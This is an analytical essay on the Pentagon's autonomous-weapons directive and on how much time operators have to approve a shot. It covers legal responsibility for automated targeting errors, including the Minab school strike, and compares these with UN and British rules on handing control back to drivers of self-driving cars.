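Unlike the FAA's guidance on autopilots, the directive sets no minimum time for the operator to answer. A weapon could request input with two seconds left and still fit the wording of the clause. The nearest thing to a minimum is the definition of an "operator-supervised" weapon, whose operators must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which implies that they have enough time. But a developer could claim to meet this definition by showing that the abort button works, without measuring whether anybody could decide to press it in time.

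The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" could also let officials blame the operator for a design fault. It covers force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". Suppose software labels an airliner as a missile and requests approval to fire, and the operator approves with a second left. The operator did not intend to hit an airliner but did intend to hit the object on the screen. The directive does not specify which intention counts. If officials go by the second, they can treat the design fault as the operator's decision.

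Requiring an operator to approve targets also reduces scrutiny of the weapon before anyone uses it. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected counts as "semi-autonomous" and needs no such approval, provided it has no autonomous mode. Its computer may still find, track and rank targets and time the shot, so long as the operator retains control over the selection. Developers therefore have a reason to add an approval click even if it makes nobody safer, though the rule alone does not show that any have acted on that incentive.

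The directive also exempts some of the fastest weapons from the senior review. These are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that arrive very quickly or in large numbers. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people, but the computer could mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile. Patriot in automatic mode appears to fit this description. The stop-or-ask clause still applies to an exempt system, but the three senior officials do not check that it complies.

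Reviewing officials check the clause, but it appears only on the list for approval before development. The list for approval before fielding covers testing, interfaces and training, but not the clause. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials have ever rejected a weapon because it gave its operator too little time.

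Both readings of the clause rest mostly on its wording. The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns happened before the rule was issued in 2012, so they cannot show how officials use the clause to assign blame. The safety reading is more convincing for weapons sent out to attack, because stopping does little harm and doesn't require the operator to respond quickly. Defensive weapons are harder to judge, because their operators may have only seconds to respond.

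### A missile at one kilometre a second

In a hypothetical example, a missile flies towards a ship at 1 km/s. The ship's radar detects the missile 40 km away, and the ship must hit it before it comes within 10 km. An interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach it. The commander has forbidden the system to fire at anything it has not classified, so under the directive the system must stop or get the operator's input if it cannot classify the missile.

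| Seconds after detection | Missile's distance | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 km | The radar detects the missile |
| 8 | 32 km | In the normal case, the computer finishes classifying it and requests approval |
| 15 | 25 km | In the difficult case, the computer gives up after seven more seconds and requests help |
| 20 | 20 km | Last moment to launch |
| 30 | 10 km | Last acceptable moment to hit the missile |
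| 40 | 0 km | The missile hits the ship if nothing has stopped it |

The missile takes 30 seconds to cover the 30 km between detection and the last acceptable point. The interceptor needs 10 of those seconds and classification takes 8, which leaves the operator 12, or 5 in the difficult case. Every second the computer spends on a doubtful object comes out of the operator's time, so the operator has the least time for the hardest cases. Five seconds is a little longer than distracted drivers took on average to touch the controls.

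A faster missile leaves the operator even less time. At 2 km/s it covers the same distance in 15 seconds, so the ship must launch by second 5, three seconds before the computer finishes classifying it. Above about 1.7 km/s the operator has no time left, even in the normal case, so a request for approval would come too late however alert the operator was.

Suppose the object in the difficult case is really a friendly aircraft. The system requests help at second 15, and the operator approves the launch at second 19. The weapon's log records that a person approved the shot. If the object is a missile and the operator does not answer, the log records an unanswered request, and the missile hits the ship. In both cases the operator is the easiest person to blame, although the computer used 15 of the 20 seconds. The log also records when each step happened, so the operator's approval protects the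 designers only if investigators ignore the times.

A better design would show the operator the object as soon as the computer detects it and flag the computer's doubt at second 8, while the computer kept working. The operator would then have 12 seconds in the difficult case too. But operators would get more requests, many about objects the computer would have classified correctly a moment later, and might learn to approve them by reflex. The directive's requirement for "transparent feedback on system status" suggests this design but does not specify how early the feedback must come.

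A minimum time would not solve the problem on its own. If the Pentagon required ten seconds, as international rules for some self-driving cars do, the normal case would meet the requirement. In the difficult case, the system could no longer rely on the operator, so somebody must decide in advance whether it holds fire or launches without approval.

### When stopping is not safe

Read literally, the clause makes stopping the default. A car can usually stop safely in an uncertain situation, but a weapon that stops while defending a ship can leave the people it protects to be killed. If the system in the example holds fire because nobody has answered, and the incoming missile is real, the missile hits the ship 20 seconds after the last chance to launch.

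The directive partly acknowledges this. Its glossary says that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", and the exemption for local defence follows the same logic. But the stop-or-ask clause treats a drone looking for a radar the same as a ship defending itself, though the two situations are very different.

Commanders could set the default according to the type of target. A ballistic missile flies on a path that no airliner can follow, so launching without an answer carries less risk of a mistake. Cruise missiles can fly at the speeds and heights of ordinary aircraft, so the same default is much more dangerous where friendly or civilian aircraft are flying. Launching by default at ballistic missiles would still sometimes be a mistake, since a false ballistic missile track led to the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003.

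Some people go further and argue that requiring a person's approval makes certain weapons less safe. A person takes time to decide and may make the mistake, as the crew of the Vincennes did. A weapon far from its operator also needs a communications link, which the enemy can jam. If the weapon must stop whenever it gets no answer, jamming the link disables it.

Whether approval helps depends on how much time operators have and what is in the sky. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a computer labels 100 objects as missiles, of which 90 are missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft. Firing at everything destroys all 10 aircraft. If operators have 12 seconds for each decision, they save six aircraft but let two missiles through by answering late or wrongly. If they have 5 seconds, they save one aircraft and let nine missiles through. Requiring approval may be worthwhile with 12 seconds but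 is hard to defend with 5.

If operators had only a veto, their late answers would let no missiles through, so the five-second operators could still save an aircraft while letting far fewer missiles through. The result reverses over a busy airport in a tense peace, where perhaps 90 of the 100 objects are aircraft and ten are missiles. With the same error rates, operators with five seconds and a consent role would save nine aircraft and let one missile through. The case against human approval is therefore strongest for short-range defence in airspace with few friendly aircraft, and much weaker near civilian traffic.

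The argument from speed also applies less well to attack, because an attacker can often choose when to act, but Pentagon planners have still extended it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of the targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The revision envisages moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This sounds like a change from requiring a human's consent to allowing a human veto. The revision adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", although it also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

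A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The directive does not guarantee this, because it allows autonomous weapons that pass review. The official may have meant only systems already in use, or may not have counted older automation, such as the Patriot system's, as AI.

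### Iran's stricter rule

Iran had a stricter rule when one of its missile units shot down Flight 752. The rule required an explicit order for every shot, and holding fire was clearly the default. The American clause only implies that default, and it applies only after a weapon has failed to stay within its limits.

Like the American clause, Iran's rule depended on someone answering in time. General Hajizadeh's remarks suggest that commanders did not expect crews to wait if no one answered.

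A strict rule that commanders do not expect their crews to follow can give the commanders more legal cover than a vague one, because a breach is easy to prove afterwards. Iran's judiciary cited such a breach when it announced the unit commander's sentence. American operators, by contrast, cannot know in advance exactly what counts as "appropriate care", and people with more time and information will later judge whether they took it.

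Near civilian air routes, the Iranian default is still the better one, because an airliner may carry hundreds of people and cannot answer a military challenge it does not hear. But it needs a backup link to headquarters and commanders who intend it to be followed. The rule would be a poor one for a ship that has 20 seconds to defend itself, since hardly any headquarters could examine the target and reply in that time.

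### The rewrite ordered in 2026

Trump signed the order to update the directive on 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the order also requires a review every year, the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers". It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Like the directive, it does not specify how much time a person must have to do so.

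Gallego (2026), a US senator, questioned in a letter whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. He first asked how the update would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole kill chain. That change would directly affect the operator's role, because software that finds, ranks and presents a target may largely determine the decision before anyone clicks. Congress may also act, since drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence bill include provisions on autonomous weapons policy, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

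The Pentagon could make a small but useful addition to the rule by requiring each weapon's developer to record how many seconds the operator has in the hardest expected case, how long trained crews took to decide correctly in tests, and what the weapon does if nobody answers. Reviewers could then reject a design that gives operators 5 seconds when crews need 15. The record would also make it harder to blame the operator for a shortage of time that the developer had measured years before.

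Better wording would not be enough if programmes ignored it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the directive requires a monitoring regime before the weapons it sends to senior review enter service, and officials cannot show that one exists if they do not know whether there will be one.

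The number of such weapons is likely to grow quickly. The Pentagon plans to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together in a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and to have it in initial operation by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

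## Legal responsibility for an operator's split-second decision in war

When a weapon needs human approval to fire, its log records who gave it. Suppose a warship's computer labels a climbing airliner as a cruise missile and requests approval to fire with five seconds left to decide. The operator trusts the label and approves, killing everyone on the airliner. International law offers several ways to hold someone responsible for those deaths, but few are likely to lead to the operator's conviction.

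### Intent, knowledge and honest mistake

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a prohibited act. According to Crootof (2016) in *War torts*, prosecutors generally have to prove that the accused acted "willfully", which means with intent or recklessness, depending on the violation. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, distinguishes three states of mind. People act with intent if they use a weapon to commit the crime, with knowledge if they are virtually certain that a crime will result, and with recklessness if they are aware that one could. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty mostly requires intent and knowledge, while customary law, which grows out of what states do, sometimes accepts recklessness.

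The operator meant to destroy a missile and did not know an airliner was there, which rules out intent and knowledge. Read literally, Heller's definition of recklessness would cover anyone who knows that computers make mistakes. Lawyers usually also require that the risk was serious and that the person consciously took it without good reason. Protecting a ship from what looks like a missile is a good reason. The argument for recklessness would be stronger if the operator had watched the same computer mislabel two airliners that morning. Heller writes that someone who keeps using a weapon after seeing it behave unpredictably could hardly plead ignorance.

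An honest mistake about the facts, even a grossly careless one, defeats all three. Heller's starkest example is a soldier who kills a small child because he takes the child's stuffed animal for a grenade. So a prosecutor could show that any competent operator would have noticed the "missile" climbing, and still lose. Crootof agrees with this result and thinks nobody should be criminally liable for a violation that no one committed willfully.

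The protection applies only to war crimes charges. National courts can convict soldiers of other offences. An Iranian court imprisoned a missile commander for firing at Flight 752 without permission, which the operator in the example did have.

### The commander, the disciplinary board and the state

Commanders can be held responsible for war crimes they failed to prevent or punish but, as Heller points out, only if a subordinate committed one. If the operator made an honest mistake rather than committing a war crime, the captain is therefore not liable either, at least under this doctrine.

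The captain could still be directly responsible for leaving the system on beside an air route while knowing it mislabelled airliners. Heller thinks the number of people involved in such a weapon may even help prosecutors, because one of them may have known what the others did not. He imagines a weapon that kills police officers because it cannot tell their uniforms from soldiers'. The person who activated it did not know this but the programmer did, so Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. That step is shakier than he suggests, since an accomplice normally helps someone else commit a crime, and in his example nobody else has committed one.

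Military discipline is a much more realistic threat to the operator. Dickinson, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls the importance of administrative accountability "overlooked". A service can reprimand or remove someone for carelessness without proving a guilty mind, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets a standard of "appropriate care". The board that applies it belongs to the organisation that bought the weapon and trained the operator, as when the Army investigated how one of its Patriot batteries shot down an F/A-18 in 2003.

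State responsibility fits the example best. The law of war requires armed forces to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and a state can break that rule even if none of its soldiers had a guilty mind. A court could ask why the navy gave an operator five seconds and no civilian flight data. But few victims reach such a court, and if the precautions were adequate, the deaths were a lawful accident and the state owes nothing. Hathaway and Squires (2026) add in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that civilians often go without compensation even when the state has acted unlawfully.

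### What a recorded approval changes

Even if the operator is unlikely to go to prison, the operator's approval can still protect other people, because it gives investigators a human decision to examine first. If the weapon had fired by itself, they would have had to start with the people who activated it, tested its software and cleared it in legal review, which government lawyers carry out before a new weapon enters service. When the log shows an operator's approval, investigators can look only at whether the operator followed the rules.

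The case can end once investigators decide whether the operator followed the rules. If the operator did, the deaths are treated as an honest mistake, and if not, a reprimand deals with the lapse. The software stays in service in both cases, and nobody has to explain why it identified a climbing airliner as a missile. The system can therefore escape scrutiny even when the operator is acquitted or only lightly punished.

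US Central Command's finding on the Tornado shootdown comes close to this pattern. It cleared the Patriot crew without explaining why the computer mistook the aircraft for a missile. The British inquiry did examine the computer, so a crew's approval of a launch doesn't prevent a wider inquiry, but it makes a narrow one easier to defend. This is an inference from a handful of investigations, and a military that wants to protect a weapon could also run a narrow inquiry when no operator was involved.

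### Sparrow's gap and two replies

Robert Sparrow argues that weapons that choose their own targets create a responsibility gap. As Schieman summarises the argument in *The Soldier's Share*, before replying to it, the moral rules for fighting a war require that someone can justly be held responsible for a wrongful killing. An autonomous weapon may do things that neither its engineers nor its commander could predict, so it would be unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Human Rights Watch (2015) made a legal version of the argument, that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability. It wants individuals held responsible because punishment deters crimes, satisfies victims and keeps them from blaming a whole people.

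An operator with five seconds to decide knows only what the computer displays about the object and has no time to find out more. Including the operator therefore provides someone to blame but adds no judgement. It still formally closes the responsibility gap, because Sparrow sees no new ethical problem as long as a human operator selects the targets.

Schieman denies that there is a responsibility gap. He treats the weapon as a sophisticated tool and argues that responsibility in war is always shared, because soldiers kill on behalf of a political community and under officers who direct them. His main example is Steven Green, an American private who murdered an Iraqi family. Green had needed a waiver to enlist because of his criminal record, and he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman blames both Green and the leaders who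 kept an obviously unfit man on duty. By the same reasoning, officers who rely on a classifier they have reason to distrust, or on an operator with too little time to decide, share the blame for what follows.

This is persuasive as an account of moral blame, but less so where Schieman relies on the legal doctrine of command responsibility, because Green committed a crime and the operator in the example did not. Green's leaders also had plenty of warning, so his case is little help with Sparrow's hardest one, in which a weapon fails in a way nobody had reason to expect.

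Heller accepts that such failures will happen and that no one will be criminally responsible for them. He replies that human soldiers also make mistakes for which nobody is responsible. For example, a bombardier commits no war crime if an unexpected wind carries his bombs into a village. Critics would therefore have to show that autonomous weapons make blameless errors more often than soldiers do. Heller thinks these critics ignore how poor human judgment is in combat.

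Heller's comparison is fair, but the number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. Suppose human teams wrongly hit 2 in every 100 targets and attack 100 a day, while an automated system wrongly hits 1 in 100 and attacks 1,000 a day. The system has half the error rate but makes ten blameless mistakes a day instead of two. His argument also doesn't close the existing gap in responsibility, and the families of the people on the airliner gain nothing from learning that a human soldier would have escaped punishment too.

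### Making the state pay

Crootof wants to compensate families for civilian harm in war without first finding a culprit. Under domestic tort law, a person can owe damages for a harm that is not a crime. In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposes an international equivalent under which states would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war. War-crimes trials would continue alongside it. In *Implementing War Torts* (2023), Crootof argues for a permanent system because special bodies for particular wars, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, tend to help only politically popular victims.

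In the example, the state would owe the families compensation because its missile killed civilians, whatever the operator believed, so it would gain nothing by showing that the operator was careless or careful. It would have to pay again each time the software repeated the mistake, which would give it a financial reason to fix the software or give operators more time. Of all the proposals here, this one does the most to remove the incentive to use the operator as a moral crumple zone.

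The states that bomb most would pay most under a compensation scheme, so they have the least reason to join. A rich state might treat the payments as a running cost, and a government that pays without admitting anything may find it easier to avoid explaining what went wrong. The United States compensated the families of those killed on Iran Air 655 without accepting legal responsibility.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, an essay published in September 2026, Elke Schwarz complains that work on "responsible AI" has narrowed mostly to whether systems comply with the law, and that lawful conduct is not always ethical. She traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, so that being responsible means answering to the people one's actions affect. She would rather ask whether current choices are leading to a more violent future. Even if a weapon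 passed its legal review, displayed a clear request and recorded a trained operator's approval, there might still be nobody who answers, in her sense, to the dead passengers' families. Her question suits governments deciding what to build, but it gives an investigator little help with a particular operator.

### The school in Minab

Blame can also move from people to machines. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the school gained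 separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016.

Many critics blamed AI at first, partly because the Pentagon had just quarrelled publicly with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its models. Three weeks later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. The compound had probably been on a target list that people compiled over many years, and the analysts had missed the new walls or failed to record the school.

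In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's internal investigation had found that some military staff relied too heavily on Maven, Palantir's targeting software, and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

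Stale data is a convenient culprit because nobody can discipline a database. But people made the decisions that left it stale and unchecked:

- An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.
- Maven helped staff cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and nobody from the teams that work to prevent civilian harm reviewed the site, as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relates. The Pentagon had cut those teams.
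- Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

One precedent is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The director of the CIA later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin", according to TRT World.

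*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) argues that blaming AI for Minab would distract from a bad process for choosing targets. Crootof is right on the evidence so far, but her article also shows how easily a machine can be blamed for what people did. She writes that the Aegis system on USS Vincennes mislabelled Iran Air 655 as a fighter, whereas the Navy's investigation found that the crew had applied the label.

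A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That finding concerns a state, and convicting a person would still require proof of a guilty mind. Whoever gave the final approval may have had no reason to doubt the target. Senior officials had far more than five seconds to decide, and if CNN's sources are right that they knew the intelligence was old and went ahead anyway, they would be closer to recklessness.

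In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, while both houses of Congress considered provisions to force its release.

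### What the UN talks settled

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

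About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a new measure. Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, and the UN human rights office had raised concerns about accountability. But the conference produced no binding rule on who answers for a weapon's mistake or how much control an operator must have. Existing law still applies, including the honest-mistake rule that would clear the operator in the example.

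A treaty on autonomous weapons might not help that operator either. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes these weapons as ones that select and attack targets without human intervention. A weapon that requests approval with five seconds left involves human intervention, so a treaty using that definition would not cover it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot "meaningfully" control. That ban could cover this weapon, but only if governments agree that five seconds is too short for meaningful control.

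## Road laws that protect the driver during a handback

Road law gives more protection to the driver of a car that drives itself while the driver does something else than the military rules described so far give to operators, none of which guarantees a minimum time to respond. A UN regulation sets how long such a car must wait for its driver to respond and what it must do if the driver never does. Under a British statute, the driver generally commits no driving offence while the car is waiting.

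Neither would have protected the drivers in Tempe or Key Largo, who had to watch the road the whole time. Separate UN rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, class driver assistance as partial automation, with the driver responsible throughout.

### Ten seconds, then the car stops

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without the driver's help. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic.

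The regulation calls the request to take over a "transition demand". If the car meets something it could not plan for, such as missing lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

| Seconds after the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Shows a visual warning with a sound, a vibration or both, and shuts off any film or game on its built-in screens. It keeps driving. |
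| 4 at the latest | Makes the warning more insistent, with a vibration if the car is moving |
| 10 at the earliest | If nobody has taken over, turns on the hazard lights and begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" |
| Until it stops | Brakes, normally no harder than 4 m/s², and halts in its lane or somewhere safer that it can reach |

At 130 km/h that braking takes about nine seconds, so if the driver never responds, the car stops about 19 seconds after the demand, having travelled just over half a kilometre. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing. For an event known in advance, such as reaching the car's motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond.

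Grabbing the wheel in response to the demand ends the automation only if the driver is also attentive, for example looking at the road or the mirrors. The driver can also override the system by steering firmly, or by braking while holding the wheel. The attention check is a better test than the hands-on-wheel check in the Teslas NHTSA studied, but it applies only at the moment of the handback, and drivers may still look away from the road afterwards, as drivers in Pipkorn's study did.

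After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may begin stopping at once instead of waiting ten seconds. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must demand that the driver take over. It must also monitor whether the driver is available, using signs such as blinking and head movements. The limits for a driver who falls asleep are loose. The car may take 30 seconds to conclude that the driver is unavailable, warn for another 15 and then wait the usual ten, so it could drive itself with the driver asleep for 55 seconds before it began to stop.

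The most important exception is an imminent collision, because the car usually cannot give ten seconds' warning. At 60 km/h, the regulation requires the sensors to detect obstacles at least 46 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in under three seconds. At 130 km/h the minimum is 150 metres, or about four seconds. The car therefore has to respond to a sudden obstacle itself, braking as hard as it can if necessary, and it may delay handing back control until the danger has passed. Uber's software in Tempe instead left the driver to handle the emergency.

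The regulation recognizes that the car will not avoid every collision, but even then the system "shall not deactivate or unreasonably switch the control strategy". A system that routinely gave up control less than a second before impact, as Autopilot did on average in NHTSA's first set of crashes, would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

The car must also record each demand and the reason for it, each emergency manoeuvre, and how the driver took over. The recorded times need only be accurate to within a second, which is enough to show whether a driver had ten seconds or one, but not to settle a dispute about the last moment of the period.

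### Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge

Regulation 157 governs how the car behaves and leaves punishment to national law. In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. The immunity does not cover the driver's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user can still commit an offence. It also excludes users who deliberately tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it should not.

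The protection can continue after the handback. Suppose the car drifts towards the next lane and the user grabs the wheel half a second before it hits a motorcycle. The user is still immune unless their driving after the takeover fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver and the crash also resulted from that driving. This addresses Elish's complaint about pilots, because the test is what the person could reasonably have done in the time left.

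The immunity ends when the car has issued a transition demand and the transition period has expired. The demand must have met the conditions of the car's authorisation, so one that was too quiet or too late to do so would not end the immunity. The user also keeps the immunity if the offence results from the car breaking certain of its handback requirements. For example, if a car was required to stop when nobody responded but drove on into a queue of traffic, the user would probably still be immune.

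In court, users must prove that they were in charge at the time and that the period had not expired, and they would depend on the car's data for this. A user who claims that the car broke its handback requirements need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

Every authorised vehicle must also have a company responsible for how it drives, as SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. The law firm Shoosmiths, in *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*, calls this company primarily responsible for offences, but the company does not simply replace the driver as the defendant. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the vehicle's authorisation, and the company can commit a crime by withholding safety information. Injured people can claim from the vehicle's insurer under a separate 2018 law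 without proving that anyone drove badly.

### Germany's rule

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn their attention away while a highly automated system drives. They must stay alert enough to take over "without delay" when the system signals them to or, even without a signal, when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer work as intended. The law requires the system to signal with enough time to spare, but does not specify how much.

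German drivers therefore have less protection than British users-in-charge would have. A driver who ignored a burst tyre or a police officer waving traffic off the road could be at fault even if the car gave no warning. In a civil case, the law also presumes the driver was at fault until they show otherwise. An advantage of the German rule is that it gives drivers a reason to act on a danger the car has missed.

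### What is in force

Only the international and German rules protect anyone on the road so far. Most of the British Act needs further regulations to bring it into effect. The government has consulted on the safety principles for authorising vehicles, but Parliament must approve them, and a further consultation on the wider framework will probably come around the turn of the year, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (October 2026). Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) forecasts broader use of approved self-driving vehicles from 2027. No British court can have tested the immunity, and no German judgment on a missed transition demand seems to have attracted attention. The protections seem good as written, but nobody knows how a court would treat a driver who says that ten seconds was too short.

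A broader UN rule, draft Regulation 185, would cover automated driving systems in general, including cars that need no human to take over. The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved it in June 2026, and it will become law unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). For cars that do need a person, the rule would require the system to check that the person is ready before handing over control and to reach a safe state if nobody responds, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*.

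### Criticisms of the road rules

The sharpest criticism is that the driver becomes liable the moment the transition period ends. Under the British Act, a user who has slept through the demand to take over is then in much the same legal position as a driver asleep at the wheel. A car that is stopping safely should rarely hurt anyone, so the user's legal risk may be small in practice. But if the car stops in a live motorway lane and a lorry hits it, prosecutors could ask why the user did not take over. A user who lost consciousness through illness would presumably have the same defence as any other driver who did.

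If the car never detects a hazard, it gives no warning. Without a demand to take over, a user in Britain would keep their immunity but could still die in the crash. In Germany, the user could also be at fault if the hazard was obvious. Immunity does not prevent such crashes. Only better sensors and braking can, or a rule like Regulation 157 that makes the car handle emergencies itself.

Manufacturers also have much control over when the system counts as driving. Under Regulation 157 they declare which situations will trigger a transition demand, and the testing authority checks their evidence. A company worried about liability could design a car that issues demands at the slightest doubt, and each demand would start the driver's time limit for taking over. The British Act limits this somewhat because the government's authorisation must specify how each feature is engaged and disengaged, according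 to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The authorities will still depend largely on what manufacturers tell them about their systems.

The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not move to the user while the system is driving, and that regulators should not underestimate the demands they place on people who must take over. It also wants drivers to understand the difference between systems that help them and systems that drive for them. That will be difficult when even a law firm's overview, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026), lists Regulation 157 under driver assistance, although under the regulation's own text the system is in primary control of the car.

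### Applying the three protections to weapons

The road rules combine a minimum warning, a safe default, and immunity until the warning period ends. The immunity would have to change slightly for a weapon, because a driver is blamed for failing to respond, while a weapon's operator is more likely to be blamed for approving the wrong target. An approval given in less than the minimum time would not count against the operator, who could still be punished for knowingly attacking a friendly aircraft or disobeying an order. Investigators would start with the people who designed and fielded a system that requested approval so late. Someone, such as a named officer in the service that bought the weapon, would have to take on the responsibility that the British Act gives to a company, or the immunity would only create a responsibility gap.

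Such an immunity would matter mostly for military discipline, since the law on war crimes already spares people who make honest mistakes.

| Weapon | Minimum warning | Safe default | Immunity until the period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that can break off | Yes, if it asks early in its dive | Yes, until it is too close to pull out | Yes |
| Drone that can return | Yes, while it has fuel | Usually | Yes |
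| Ship's last-ditch missile defence | No | No | Yes |

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose it dives at 50 metres a second and can pull out until it is 200 metres from the target. To give the operator ten seconds to respond, it must prompt them at least 700 metres away. A prompt at 400 metres leaves four seconds. If nobody responds, it can climb and go on circling, but unlike a stopped car, it cannot wait indefinitely. When its battery runs low, it has to come down with its warhead, so its designers must choose in advance a safe place for it to land or a way to disarm it.

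The drone that carries its weapons separately is most like the car. It can hold its fire for ten seconds or a minute while the operator looks at the target, and fly home if the operator doesn't answer. Giving the minimum warning only uses fuel and perhaps loses the target. Going home is less safe when soldiers on the ground are relying on the drone to stop an attack, and the return flight carries its own risk, as the Tornado shootdown showed. But a drone that turns back without firing is very unlikely to kill the wrong people, and commanders could meet all three conditions with few changes to how the drone works.

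The operator of a ship's gun or short-range missile can be given the immunity, but not a ten-second warning. An incoming missile first seen six kilometres away and travelling at 600 metres a second arrives in ten seconds, so holding fire during the warning would let a real missile through. The operator should not be held responsible for individual shots that nobody could have checked.

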